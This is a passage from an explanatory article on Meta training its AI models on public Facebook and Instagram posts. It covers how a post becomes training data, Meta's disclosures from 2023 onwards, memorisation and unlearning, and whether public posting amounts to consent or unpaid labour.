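# Is AI Training on Public Social Media Posts Unpaid Labour? Meta's 2023 Disclosure and the Argument over Consent and Pay

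## How a public post becomes training data

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text or images on request. Developers train these models by adjusting their internal numbers on a very large set of examples until they can produce similar material. Many of the examples come from the public internet, including social media. In September 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had used public photos and text posts from both services to help train its new AI models. Meta did not ask the people who made those posts for permission or pay them.

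The dispute that followed is partly about privacy and permission, and partly about work. AI developers pay for chips, electricity, engineers and data labellers, but they mostly do not pay the people whose photos and sentences they train on. Whether those people did unpaid work for the developers depends partly on what happens to a post after it is published.

A public post is a photo, video, caption or comment that anyone can see. Datenschutz Hamburg's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from the city's data protection authority, defines a post as public if the user has not restricted who can see it. Old posts count as well as new ones. Meta said in *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly*, a 2023 statement, that it does not train on private messages with friends and family.

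### From upload to training

Suppose someone takes a photo of a beach and posts it to a public Instagram account with the caption "Low tide at Whitby with my sister". At this point the photo is an ordinary file on Meta's servers, and its owner can delete it.

Most developers would have to get such a photo from an outside source. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the usual routes: automated tools that download material in bulk from websites, ready-made collections, licences from publishers and data dealers, and material from a company's own users. Meta can use the last route because it already has the photo.

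Meta's own engineers have described in detail what the company does with images after that. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) explains how they built an image generator of the same name from 1.1 billion images with accompanying text. They call the collection "internal" and say little more about it, so this section reconstructs what a picture like the beach photo would go through.

Early in the process, software discards images that are offensive, have too much writing laid over them, score badly for visual appeal, or don't match their accompanying text. Dai and colleagues list these filters when describing a smaller, later dataset, but they call them standard steps for gathering large ones. A holiday photo of a beach captioned "Low tide at Whitby" would probably pass the last filter, but the same photo captioned "needed this" might well fail. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the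 developers of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images, discarded about 90% of an initial 50 billion. Developers also remove duplicates and clean up text, which sometimes removes the name of a work's author or owner.

If developers keep the photo, they add it to the dataset with some text. The text may be the owner's or a caption generated by a computer.

Then comes pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. A model of this kind is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights, which start out random. The Copyright Office illustrates the principle with a model that has only two. A first guess at how advertising drives sales might be

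sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000

and after repeated comparison with real sales figures, training might have moved it to

sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500.

An image generator works on the same principle with far more numbers. Emu is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. To train it on the beach photo, software first compresses the photo into a smaller grid of numbers and adds random noise. The network takes in the noisy grid and the caption and computes an estimate of the noise. The software compares the estimate with the noise it really added, and then shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

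new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error).

The model trains on images in batches, so each adjustment to its weights is based on the combined error on many images, and later batches adjust the same weights again. The photo contributes only very slightly to how the model renders wet sand, or two people standing in the distance.

The caption can also be used to train a language model, which produces text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Here the words themselves are the training example. Training makes the model slightly more likely to predict "Whitby" after "Low tide at", and does the same at every other point in the sentence. According to Datenschutz Hamburg, Meta's use of European posts includes training its Llama models in this way.

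### Fine-tuning, likes and paid annotation

After pre-training, Emu could depict a wide range of subjects, but its pictures were often not very attractive. Meta addressed this by fine-tuning the model, which meant training it further, for a much shorter time, on a small set of selected images. Dai and colleagues' account of how they chose the images covers three quite different things that people do for a model.

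Meta's researchers started from a pool of billions of images. Automatic filters cut it to a few hundred million, and further filters, including what the researchers call "proprietary signals (e.g., number of likes)", cut it to 200,000. Annotators whom Meta had trained for the task then reduced it to 20,000. Specialists who knew photography picked the final 2,000, following written guidance on composition, lighting, colour and background. They had to consider, among other things, whether a picture was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. Someone then wrote a new caption for each image.

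The person who posted a photo supplied the example, and the people who liked it supplied a judgement of it, probably without knowing that their likes might help to sort training data. The annotators made in some ways the same judgement, about whether the picture was good, but they did so because Meta had engaged them to, with training and instructions. Paid annotation is work by any definition, while posts and likes are disputed. Posts and likes also differ from each other, because a photo may have taken an hour and some skill, while a like takes a moment and has value only in large numbers.

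In blind comparisons, evaluators preferred the look of pictures from the Emu model fine-tuned on the small set to those from the version that was only pre-trained, 82.9% of the time on one collection of prompts and 91.2% on another. The other 1.1 billion images still mattered. Dai and colleagues hypothesise that pre-training had already given the model the ability to make beautiful pictures, and that fine-tuning steered it towards doing so consistently.

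### Why the model does not store the photo, and why it sometimes reproduces one

Meta's Emu model is too small to store copies of most of the images it was trained on. Its main network has 2.8 billion weights, and Meta pre-trained it on 1.1 billion images, which comes to about two and a half weights per image. A picture at Emu's full output size of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, takes more than three million numbers. Even in the compressed form that Emu works on, a grid of 128 by 128 points with 16 values at each, it takes about 262,000. There is also no place in the weights where one could look for a particular photo.

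Two and a half is only an average, and a model can devote much more of its capacity to some images than to others. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) starts from the established finding that image generators "memorize" certain training images and can reproduce them exactly or almost exactly. The usual explanation is that these images appear repeatedly in the training data. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers duplicated some of the training images in a standard collection of small pictures. The model then produced near-copies of the duplicated pictures, while the rest still enabled it to generate new images.

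Researchers are less sure why models mostly don't copy single images. One possible reason is that a developer with a big enough dataset stops training before copying begins. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) trained models on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels in grey, and compared the error on those photographs with the error on 2,048 held-back ones. Memorisation shows up as a gap between the two errors. With more photographs, the gap opened later, and with 32,768 the errors were still close together after 11 million training steps. These images are tiny and the collections are small next to Meta's, and *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) treats the general question as open. Researchers have proposed limits on capacity, the training procedure and the design of the networks as explanations,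 but nobody has worked out how these interact.

The risk is probably low for the beach photo, because its owner posted it once. It is higher for a picture that thousands of accounts have reposted, unless the developer removed the duplicates. The risk may also be higher for the 2,000 fine-tuning images, because Meta ran that stage for up to 15,000 steps with 64 images at a time, or as many as 480 passes over each picture. Dai and colleagues warn that training for too long causes overfitting, in which a model fits its examples too closely, and they stopped early for that reason.

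### Why removal is difficult

The owner may later want the photo removed. Deleting the post removes the file from Instagram, and a developer can easily remove it from a training dataset, since a dataset is a list of separate items. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly locate one example's contribution among a trained model's weights and delete it. The reliable method is to take the example out of the dataset and train a new model from scratch. For today's largest models that is often prohibitively expensive, and a developer is unlikely to do it for one beach photo.

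Machine unlearning is the research field that looks for cheaper ways than full retraining to remove data from a model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, sets out its strict sense. Given the full dataset D and the part to forget, F, unlearning succeeds if it produces a model close to one retrained on D without F. Some methods achieve this exactly by arranging training so that only part of it needs repeating. Others alter the existing weights and offer a statistical guarantee of closeness, but according to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all of those are for older kinds of model, such as ones that sort pictures into dogs and cats, and do not carry over directly to generative AI.

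Much of what is called unlearning in generative AI is suppression, in which the developer blocks certain outputs but the training data's influence stays in the weights. The technique that Zhao and colleagues propose, for example, steers the model away from a memorised image during generation. Suppression may be enough for someone worried about seeing a copy of their photo, but it doesn't help someone who objects to having contributed at all. Removing a photo's influence doesn't guarantee much about outputs either. A model retrained without the Whitby picture would still produce beaches at low tide because it would have learned from plenty of other pictures.

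Regulators have put the point more bluntly than the researchers. Datenschutz Hamburg states that training data enters a model "irrevocably". *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), uses the same word but adds that extraction is not ordinarily possible "at this point at least". Strictly speaking, retraining a model without the data would remove it, but the regulators are right about what a user can expect to happen to a model already in service.

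### Training and reference use

A post can also end up in an AI product without any training. In July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let people type the name of a public Instagram account into a request and get a picture that drew on that account's content. This is reference use, in which someone gives a finished model a particular post to make one output, and the model's weights don't change. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes the underlying ability to combine people, clothing, objects and settings from several images in the prompt.

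Some reports conflated training on photos with using them as input. The Philippine newspaper SunStar headlined its report *Meta uses your Instagram photos to train AI*, but the article describes account-tagging. In *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), the law firm CMS wrote that concerns about the feature centred on the use of public content "to train an AI image generator". The Reuters journalists Bueno Rebolledo and Dey more precisely described the photos as input in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

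Reference use singles out an identifiable person, often for their face, and people fear being impersonated or ridiculed. Training takes a tiny amount from each of a great many people, few of whom could ever point to the result. Reference use is also easier to stop. An update to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) records that Meta had withdrawn the feature by the afternoon of 10 July, after launching it on 7 July, although this did not remove pictures that people had already made and downloaded. There is no comparable way to switch off training, and withdrawing the feature did not undo any training on the same accounts' posts.

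### Opt-in and opt-out

The row over Muse Image was largely about defaults. An opt-in rule lets a company use a person's material only after that person agrees, while an opt-out rule lets it use the material unless the person objects. Meta made its tagging feature opt-out. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), the talent agency CAA demanded an opt-in rule, while the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and everyone else on Instagram to opt out. SunStar reported that public profiles were "automatically opted in", and CMS wrote of an "automatic opt-in", but a scheme that enrols people without asking them is an opt-out scheme.

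Opt-in and opt-out rules may have much the same effect on people who follow the news and know where the settings are. They differ for everyone else, because silence counts as refusal under opt-in and as consent under opt-out.

The date of an objection also matters. Meta began training AI on European users' public posts on 27 May 2025, on an opt-out basis. If the owner of the beach photo objected in June, the objection would cover only future training, according to Datenschutz Hamburg's notice, and not any use Meta had already made of the photo.

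## What Meta disclosed in September 2023

On 27 September 2023, at its annual Connect conference, Meta announced its first AI tools for consumers. The main one was Meta AI, an assistant that could hold a conversation and make pictures. That week, Mike Clark, a director of product management, explained what the company had trained it on in a post on Meta's website, and Nick Clegg, the president of global affairs, did so in an interview with Reuters.

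Clark wrote in *Privacy Matters* that Meta had trained its models on a mix of public information from the web, licensed data and information from its own products. Public posts from Instagram and Facebook, "including photos and text", were part of the mix. Clark mentioned this in one sentence of a long post about how carefully Meta handled personal information, and referred readers to a new Privacy Guide for information about their rights. The post gives no figure for how much user material Meta used and does not mention payment.

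In an interview reported in Reuters' *Meta's new AI assistant trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts*, Clegg confirmed that Meta had used text and photos from public posts, and said that the "vast majority" of its training data was publicly available. The company had tried to leave out datasets with "a heavy preponderance of personal information". He gave the example of LinkedIn, which Meta had avoided because of privacy concerns.

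LinkedIn is a strange example, because a CV is hardly more personal than a family's holiday photos. Meta's legal position may explain the difference better. Werdmuller (2024) pointed out in *Zuckerberg's Going to Use Your Instagram Photos to Train His AI Machines* that people who post on Meta's services grant it rights over what they post. Those rights would help Meta if courts decided that training on other people's material infringes copyright. Clegg expected a "fair amount of litigation" over this, but thought that training was covered by fair use, the American doctrine that permits limited use of protected works. Some developers were already paying for pictures. Reuters noted that OpenAI had signed a six-year deal that summer to train on the libraries of Shutterstock, which supplies stock images, video and music.

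Some coverage misreported Clegg's remarks. Axios reported in *Meta says its AI trains on your Instagram posts* that the "vast majority" of the data came from publicly available posts, including those on Facebook and Instagram. Clegg had said only that most of the data was publicly available, which could mean web pages of any kind. Clark listed public web data and Meta's own data separately, so most of the material may well have come from outside Facebook and Instagram.

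### Private posts and private messages

Clark and Clegg both said that Meta had left out private posts and did not train on private messages between friends and family.

On 21 November 2025, Meta qualified the promise about messages by adding an exception to Clark's post. The company may train on messages if "you or someone in the chat" chooses to share them with its AI. Meta called this a clarification, and Clark had already written that the company would use what people told its AI features to improve its products. But the exception also affects people who never use those features. If a woman messages her sister about a medical test, and the sister pastes the message into a question for Meta AI, Meta may train on the message.

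### Llama 2 and the chat assistant

By contrast, Clark wrote that the training data for Llama 2 "didn't include Meta user data". Meta had released the language model in July 2023 for researchers and businesses to use.

Meta built the new assistant's chat functions on a custom version of Llama 2. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company had added some publicly available and annotated datasets to that model, and had used the public posts to train Emu, the image generator. By this account, the posts were not used for the chat functions.

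Clark's account is less clear because he wrote that Meta had used text as well as photos for the models behind the new features, without distinguishing between the chat model and the image model. The text may have been only the photos' captions, since an image generator needs both. Or some written posts may have gone into the chat model with the added datasets. The spokesperson's account makes captions more likely, but not certain. Someone who had only written comments on a village Facebook page may therefore have contributed nothing to Meta AI in 2023.

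Llama 2 also shows that Meta could build a strong language model without its users' posts, though Meta did use them for later models. The Australian news agency AAP reported in September 2024 that Meta had told a Senate committee it trained Llama on public posts. The *Meta Transparency Report*, by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes Meta's Llama 4 documentation, which lists public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's exchanges with Meta AI among its data sources. Meta trained one Llama 4 model on about 40 trillion tokens (words, parts of words or pieces of images) and another on about 22 trillion, but the documentation does not break these totals down by source.

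### Where Emu's pictures came from

The paper on Emu never names Instagram or Facebook as the source of its pictures.

Dai and colleagues describe the pre-training dataset only as "internal". That could equally mean pictures from Meta's own services or a collection the company had assembled from the web and picture agencies and kept to itself. They also don't say where the larger pool behind the fine-tuning images came from or whether the two sets overlapped.

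Meta used likes to narrow that pool to 200,000 pictures, which is the paper's best clue to where they came from. A picture has likes only if someone posted it on a service that counts them, and Meta owns only the counts from its own services. Many of the 200,000 were therefore almost certainly Facebook or Instagram posts, and many of the 2,000 that annotators finally chose probably were too.

The paper gives no comparably good clue to the source of the 1.1 billion pre-training images. Dai and colleagues say the captions in the pre-training data "tend to be noisy", but that is true of web text in general as well as Instagram captions. The link to users' posts comes from the spokesperson who told Reuters that Meta had trained Emu on them.

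Journalists then combined the total in the Emu paper, which doesn't say where the images came from, with the spokesperson's statement, which named a source but gave no total. In December 2023 Meta gave its image generator its own website, and the technology site Ars Technica reported that the company had trained Emu on 1.1 billion public Facebook and Instagram images. beSpacific's *Meta’s new AI image generator* quotes the article. Tangermann, in *Meta’s New Image-Generating AI Is Trained on Your Instagram and Facebook Posts*, repeated the figure and credited Ars Technica. VentureBeat wrongly said that the Emu paper itself disclosed this. The claim may still be true, since Meta could have taken the whole dataset from its own services, but Clark had described the posts only as "part of the data" for the new models.

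Five annotators compared each pair of pictures, one from the fine-tuned Emu and one from the version that was only pre-trained. Without seeing the prompt, they chose the more attractive picture or declared a tie. The fine-tuned version won 82.9% of the time and the pre-trained version 15.4%. Meta had trained both versions on the same 1.1 billion images, so the gap reflects the 2,000 fine-tuning images and the work of the people who chose and captioned them, rather than what users contributed.

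Another experiment in the paper shows that 100 of the chosen images were enough to produce most of the improvement. Before fine-tuning, Emu beat SDXL, a rival image generator, in 24.8% of comparisons. After fine-tuning on a random 100 of the images it won 60.3%, and with all 2,000 it won 67%. A different random 100 would probably have done about as well. The final 2,000 photos therefore improved Emu a great deal as a group, but Meta could easily have done without any one of them. Neither experiment compares Emu with a model trained on no users' posts at all.

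### Zuckerberg's hundreds of billions of images

Meta made larger claims about its data to investors. On an earnings call on 1 February 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Facebook and Instagram held "hundreds of billions of publicly shared images" and tens of billions of public videos. Sternlicht (2024), reporting the call for Fortune, called this data Meta's "secret weapon" against its competitors. Zuckerberg estimated that the data set was larger than Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. He gave no unit for the comparison, so it is unclear how he measured images and videos against web pages.

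Zuckerberg was counting what people had posted, not what Meta had trained on. Werdmuller summarised the remarks as a statement that Meta trains on the data, which is a natural reading because, as VentureBeat reported, Zuckerberg was talking about the material that goes into training a model. But Meta had good reason to show investors how much data it could draw on, and the amount available is weak evidence of how much the company had used.

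Put beside the Emu paper, the figure gives a rough idea of the odds for a single post. Suppose that there were 200 billion public images, about the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, and that all of Emu's 1.1 billion came from among them. Then Meta used about 0.55% of what it had:

1.1 billion ÷ 200 billion = 0.0055, or about one image in 180.

The share would be even smaller if the stock was larger or some images came from elsewhere. So the photo of the beach at Whitby was probably not in Emu's training data. If Meta had chosen at random, someone with 1,000 public photos could have expected five or six to be included. But developers filter for quality, so a good photographer's chances were presumably better. These odds also cover only one model from 2023, and Meta has trained many others.

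### The evidence to the Australian Senate

On 11 September 2024, Meta gave more detail about how old the posts were, when Melinda Claybaugh, its global director of privacy policy, appeared before an Australian Senate inquiry into AI. Senator Tony Sheldon asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its AI products. According to RNZ's *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*, Claybaugh answered "we have not done that". Senator David Shoebridge then said that Meta had taken all the photos and text from every public post on Instagram or Facebook since 2007, unless people had consciously set them to private, and Claybaugh replied "Correct".

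Fortune (2024) accordingly reported that Meta had scraped the public photos and posts of every adult user in Australia. A one-word answer to a long question is weak evidence for "every", and judging by Emu's figures, at least one model probably used only a small fraction of what was available. More likely, every public post by an adult was eligible for training. The inquiry's final report is more careful. Its chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* (Parliament of Australia) records Meta's confirmation that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram content published since 2007. Anything from before 2010 must have come from Facebook, since Instagram opened that year.

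Claybaugh also told the hearing that Meta didn't use data from the accounts of people under 18. Under questioning, she acknowledged that it did use photos of children if adults had posted them publicly, AAP reported. A child who has never had an account can therefore appear in the training data. Australians could keep their posts out by hiding them from public view, but Meta did not offer them an opt-out.

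When asked whether someone posting in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to have their posts used to train a technology that would not exist for more than a decade, Claybaugh said, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know." The committee sent a written follow-up question, which Meta did not answer.

Meta left other written questions unanswered, including whether it had also trained on content from its messaging services, Messenger and WhatsApp. The opposition Coalition's senators, who disagreed with the committee on much else, made the same complaint (McGrath and Reynolds, in *Dissenting report*). Meta's failure to answer is not evidence that it used the messages, and Clark's post had already ruled out private messages with friends and family. Still, it is odd that Meta didn't repeat that public statement to the committee a year later. Meta also did not tell the committee whether it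 trained on photos posted by children who had since turned 18.

Australian law gave the committee little means of checking the answers it did get. Ford and Jethani (2024), writing for the University of Technology Sydney the day after the hearing, noted that companies such as Meta did not have to reveal what data they used. They concluded that people would have to take Meta's word that it excluded private posts and children's accounts.

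### The current models

Meta's assistant no longer runs on Llama 2. Fortune (2026) reports that it now runs on a newer model, Muse Spark, and that Muse Image and Muse Video make pictures and video.

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image, dated 6 July, lists "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook" among the sources, with data collected up to April 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, dated 8 July, has the same wording, with data up to June. In both, Meta confirms that it also trained on what people typed into its AI and that it had commercial licences for some of the other material,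 but it doesn't name the licensors or give the terms.

The summaries are vague about quantity, partly because the form only requires developers to choose a size band for each type of data. For the text in Muse Image, Meta chose the band from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, whose upper limit is 10,000 times the lower one. For images and video in both models, it chose "more than 10 trillion". This can't be compared with Emu's 1.1 billion images because Meta doesn't state how many tokens it counts per image.

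The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The part on user data did much better, with 86% for transparency and full marks for usefulness. Yet apart from ticked boxes, that part contains little more than a statement that the data came from "1st party services like Facebook and Instagram". A developer can evidently score well on this part without telling users how much of their material it used.

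On a general page about its training data, Meta credits public and licensed data with the "breadth and quality" that its models need for general intelligence. It says public content from its own products helps the models to be "contextually aware" and to behave as people expect. That would make users' posts useful but secondary. This view would favour Meta if users ever asked for payment, and Meta offers no measurements on the page to support it.

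### What is established, inferred and undisclosed

Meta's own statements and papers establish several things. It had little reason to invent them, since most of them invited criticism.

- Meta trained the models behind its 2023 AI features partly on public Instagram and Facebook posts, including photos and text. Emu was one of those models.
- Meta still trains on public posts. They are among the sources for Llama 4, Muse Spark and Muse Image.
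- The posts that Meta has used in training date back as far as 2007, and include photos of children that adults made public.
- Meta's researchers used the number of likes to help choose the pictures for fine-tuning Emu.

Other claims are inferences, and some are much safer than others.

- Many of Emu's fine-tuning pictures were users' posts. This is close to certain because of the likes.
- Meta left out private posts. It has said so consistently since 2023, and a false statement would be a serious risk for a company under this much scrutiny. But Stanford CRFM found no disclosure that any outside party had direct access to the training data, so the claim rests on Meta's word.
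- All 1.1 billion of Emu's pre-training images came from Facebook and Instagram. This is possible, but it is a guess that many outlets have reported as fact.
- Written posts helped to train the chat model of 2023. Clark's wording allows it, and the spokesperson's account makes it unlikely.

The undisclosed matters are mostly the ones that a claim for payment would turn on.

- **Shares of data.** Meta has not published the proportion of any model's training data that came from users' posts. Stanford CRFM gave it no credit on this point, and offered as a model answer a simple breakdown such as "Social media 40%, code repositories 30%".
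- **The number of people.** Even if all of Emu's pre-training images were users' posts, they could have come from 110 million people with ten pictures each or from 11 million with a hundred each. Nobody outside Meta can tell which is closer.
- **The effect on quality.** To measure it, Meta would have to train the same model with and without the posts and compare the results. It may have done this privately, but it has published no such comparison for Emu, Llama 4 or the Muse models.

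## Whether posting publicly amounts to consent

Meta didn't ask users before training on their posts. If users consented, they did so earlier and indirectly, by accepting Meta's terms and posting publicly.

Most accounts of valid consent set five conditions. People must know roughly what they are agreeing to, agree to a particular use or kind of use, be free to refuse, do something that shows agreement, and be able to withdraw it later. European data protection law sets much the same conditions. A woman who gives her neighbour a key so that he can water her plants has consented to his coming into the flat but not to his holding a party there, and she can ask for the key back.

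Some uses need no consent. A reviewer, for example, may quote a novel without asking the novelist. So even if users didn't consent to training, one would need a further argument, about exploitation, to show that Meta wronged them by not paying.

### The licence and the privacy policy

In September 2023 Facebook and Instagram had separate terms, both dated 26 July 2022, with almost identical copyright licences. Under Meta's *Terms of Service*, which cover Facebook, users keep ownership of what they post but allow the company to "host, use, distribute, modify, run, copy", display and translate it, and to make derivative works from it. The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, so Meta pays nothing for it, and Meta can pass it on to other companies. Any use must be consistent with the user's privacy settings.

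These words are probably broad enough to cover training, which involves copying and using pictures. But Meta takes the Facebook licence "solely" to run and improve its own products and services, which it sets out in the first part of the terms. Meta wrote there that it developed artificial intelligence so that people could use its products safely, whatever their physical ability and wherever they lived. Its examples were software that describes photos to people with poor sight and systems that detect abuse. Meta can argue that training an image generator falls within these purposes because the generator is also a Meta product, though a user who read the examples would have pictured tools for running Facebook. The argument would be harder to make for a model that Meta gives away for other businesses to run.

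Meta's *Terms of Use* for Instagram has no "solely" clause. It also requires users to agree to the privacy policy, which matters because a copyright licence covers the beach photo only as a picture, not as information about who was at Whitby and with whom.

Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2023), in the American version that took effect on 15 June, lists a purpose that is missing from the corresponding list in Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2022), which is to use people's information to "understand and enable creation of content like text, images and videos". Most readers that June would probably have thought of filters and editing tools. In hindsight it looks like a reference to generative AI, because Meta used a similar phrase a year later in its European policy. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe* describes that policy, in which Meta said it would use posts to develop AI technology. Naidu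 (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's policy of December 2025 listed "developing and improving AI at Meta" as a new purpose for posts and comments. These later policies show that Meta could describe training in ordinary words, which it did not do in the purpose it added in 2023.

What Meta told users about the 2022 documents creates a further difficulty for it. In *Here's What You Need to Know About Our Updated Privacy Policy* (2022), Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, assured them that the changes did not let the company "collect, use or share your data in new ways". By this account, the 2022 documents permitted generative AI training only if the earlier ones already had, and hardly anyone could have guessed that from reading the earlier ones.

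### Unread terms and unforeseen purposes

The case for consent has three steps:

1. Everyone with an account accepted terms that gave Meta a broad licence over their posts.
2. They made their posts public when they could have limited them to friends.
3. Anyone who disliked what Meta did with posts could have deleted them or left.

The first step is questionable because hardly anyone reads the terms. Bosher (2018), in *Ten things you should know about Instagram's terms of use*, put their reading level close to that of a university text, though Instagram accepts users from the age of 13. The privacy policy is worse. Gelling (2024), in *Facebook and Instagram are using your posts to train generative AI*, an article for Consumer NZ, used a word processor to count its length at almost 20,000 words, which would take about an hour and twenty minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

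Courts often hold people to terms they accepted without reading, because otherwise companies could hardly deal with millions of customers. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn defended a version of this rule in 1960. In his view, someone who signs a standard form agrees specifically to the few main terms, such as the price, and gives "blanket assent" to the others as long as they aren't unreasonable. The customer trusts the company not to have put anything startling in the small print.

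Llewellyn's view supports Meta's case on advertising, since most users know roughly how Facebook makes its money. It supports the case for generative AI much less. When people posted most of the photos in question, no consumer product used a billion photos to build an image generator, so users had no general expectation whose details the small print could supply. They also couldn't have learned about this use from a licence to "use" a photo.

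Meta's defenders can reply that people accept unforeseen uses of public speech all the time. A letter to a newspaper in 1985 may have ended up in a historian's book, a linguist's word counts and a searchable web archive. The writer foresaw none of this, yet few people would say the historian had wronged the writer. Requiring fresh consent for every new use would make recent history much harder to write.

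This is probably Meta's best reply, but it supports the view that no consent was needed. The historian doesn't claim that the letter-writer agreed to the book. People tolerate the quotation because history is worth having and being quoted does the writer little harm. Someone could defend training in the same way, by weighing its benefits against its harms, but that defence doesn't rest on the terms of service.

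### What "public" means

Making a post public looks more like real consent than clicking through terms does, because it is a decision about who may see a particular post. Often, though, the user never made that decision, because adults' Instagram accounts are public by default.

Leaving a setting alone can count as agreement. The philosopher A. John Simmons discussed the conditions in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), using the example of a chairman who tells a company's board that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks for objections. If nobody objects, they have all consented. But the board members know that the chairman has asked them a question and roughly how long they have to answer, and objecting is easy and would do them little harm. Users who left their accounts public before September 2023 didn't know there was a question about AI training.

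Meta's own terms conflict with the argument that a public post is open to everybody, including AI developers. They forbid anyone, including other companies that want public posts, to "access or collect data from our Products using automated means" without Meta's permission. Under these rules, a person can make a post public without making it available for bulk collection.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, explains why this is a reasonable way to think. She set it out in a 2004 article and then in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that information always moves within some social setting, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, and that each setting has norms about how it should move. A patient tells a doctor about an illness, and the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Nissenbaum therefore rejects the idea that information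 is either private and protected or public and free for any use. It would be a breach for the employer to learn of the illness even if the patient had talked about it openly in the waiting room.

Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. The beach photo is of the owner and the sister, and it shows a day out. The owner sends it, and it is received by friends and passing strangers, who may look at it for as long as the owner leaves it up. When Meta trains on the photo, it receives it in a new role, as a product developer. The terms also change, because deleting the post no longer ends the use.

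On Nissenbaum's account, a change like this suggests that something may be wrong but doesn't settle the matter. The next step is to ask whether the new flow of information serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting as well as the old one did. Meta could argue that it does, since slightly adjusting how a model draws wet sand reveals nothing about the family. That argument is reasonable for most holiday photos but weaker for a caption that names a person and an illness. The theory is about personal information, so it applies less to someone who objects that Meta used their skill.

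Critics also worry that the theory relies too much on existing norms. If every large company trains on public posts for another ten years, people may come to expect it, and the training would no longer breach a norm even though no one had agreed to it. Nissenbaum's second step is meant to address this, but people who disagree about the value of generative AI will disagree about its result.

### The option of leaving

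Many school parents and running clubs use Facebook to arrange things. A parent who leaves misses the messages, because the rest of the group stays. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He wrote that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by declining to jump into the sea.

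Leaving Instagram is far less serious than drowning, and a choice can be voluntary even when the alternative involves a loss. Gelling told New Zealanders that deleting their accounts was the only way to opt out, but Meta has said since 2023 that it doesn't train on private posts. Users could have kept their accounts and contacts and shown new photos only to friends, which would have been a small sacrifice for most holiday pictures. The objection that refusing was too hard is therefore weaker than the objection that users weren't informed. Many users had a fairly easy way to refuse, but they had no particular reason to use it until Meta disclosed the training.

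Withdrawing consent raises a similar problem. Both of Meta's licences end when the company deletes the content from its systems, which can take 90 days, plus up to another 90 for backups. Deleting the file doesn't undo any training a model has already done on it.

Consent often can't be withdrawn once someone has acted on it. A person who gives an interview can't take back a quotation after the newspaper has printed it, but they knew beforehand that the newspaper would print it. People need a warning before they make a decision they can't undo, and Meta didn't explain its use of public posts in its first models until it launched the products, after the models had been trained.

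### Three hard cases

In 2009, Facebook rewrote its terms after users protested about an earlier change. In replies to user comments, published by VentureBeat, Facebook said it had removed the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable" from the licence and that the licence would end when a user deleted the content. Some users had wanted changes to the terms to be opt-in only, but Facebook offered notice, a chance to comment and, if enough people took part, a vote. An early version of the licence, now in a court file, let Facebook "use any IP content that you post" without listing purposes.

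A student who followed all this had good reason to think that users would have a say in what came next. Meta's case has to rest on what she did afterwards. Under the 2022 terms, people accept an update if they "continue to use our Products", so she accepted it if she was still logging in. But if she stopped in 2012 and left the photo up, she never agreed to the later terms even by Meta's own rule, and neither did a user who died in 2015. Meta has only the old licence for their posts, and nobody could have given informed consent to an image generator in 2009. A Cologne court, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), held that users could expect AI training on what they posted from 26 June 2024 onwards, which is fifteen years after the graduation photo was posted.

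The sister in the beach photo is a bystander who didn't agree to any terms for it or choose its privacy setting. She may not have an account, and she can't delete the picture. If she is four years old, she can't consent to its use either. Instagram's terms deal with people like her by requiring the person who posts to promise that they "own or have obtained all necessary rights" to the content. Whoever took the photo usually holds the copyright and can license it, but they can't consent on her behalf to what a company does with her face.

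The argument that posting publicly amounts to consent doesn't apply to a person who appears in someone else's photo, because she did nothing that could count as agreeing. One can still argue that training on her picture is harmless, as people do about strangers in the background of a news photograph, but that is an argument for training without consent. The Hamburg data protection authority (2024) noted that Meta also buys training data from other companies, so the data may include people who have never used its services, and that these people could object only afterwards.

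A wedding photographer puts her best work on a public Instagram account because couples look there. She chose the public setting deliberately and, as a professional, may even have read the licence, so in those respects her consent is better than most people's. But strangers can't see a private account, so refusing consent by switching to one would mean giving up much of her advertising.

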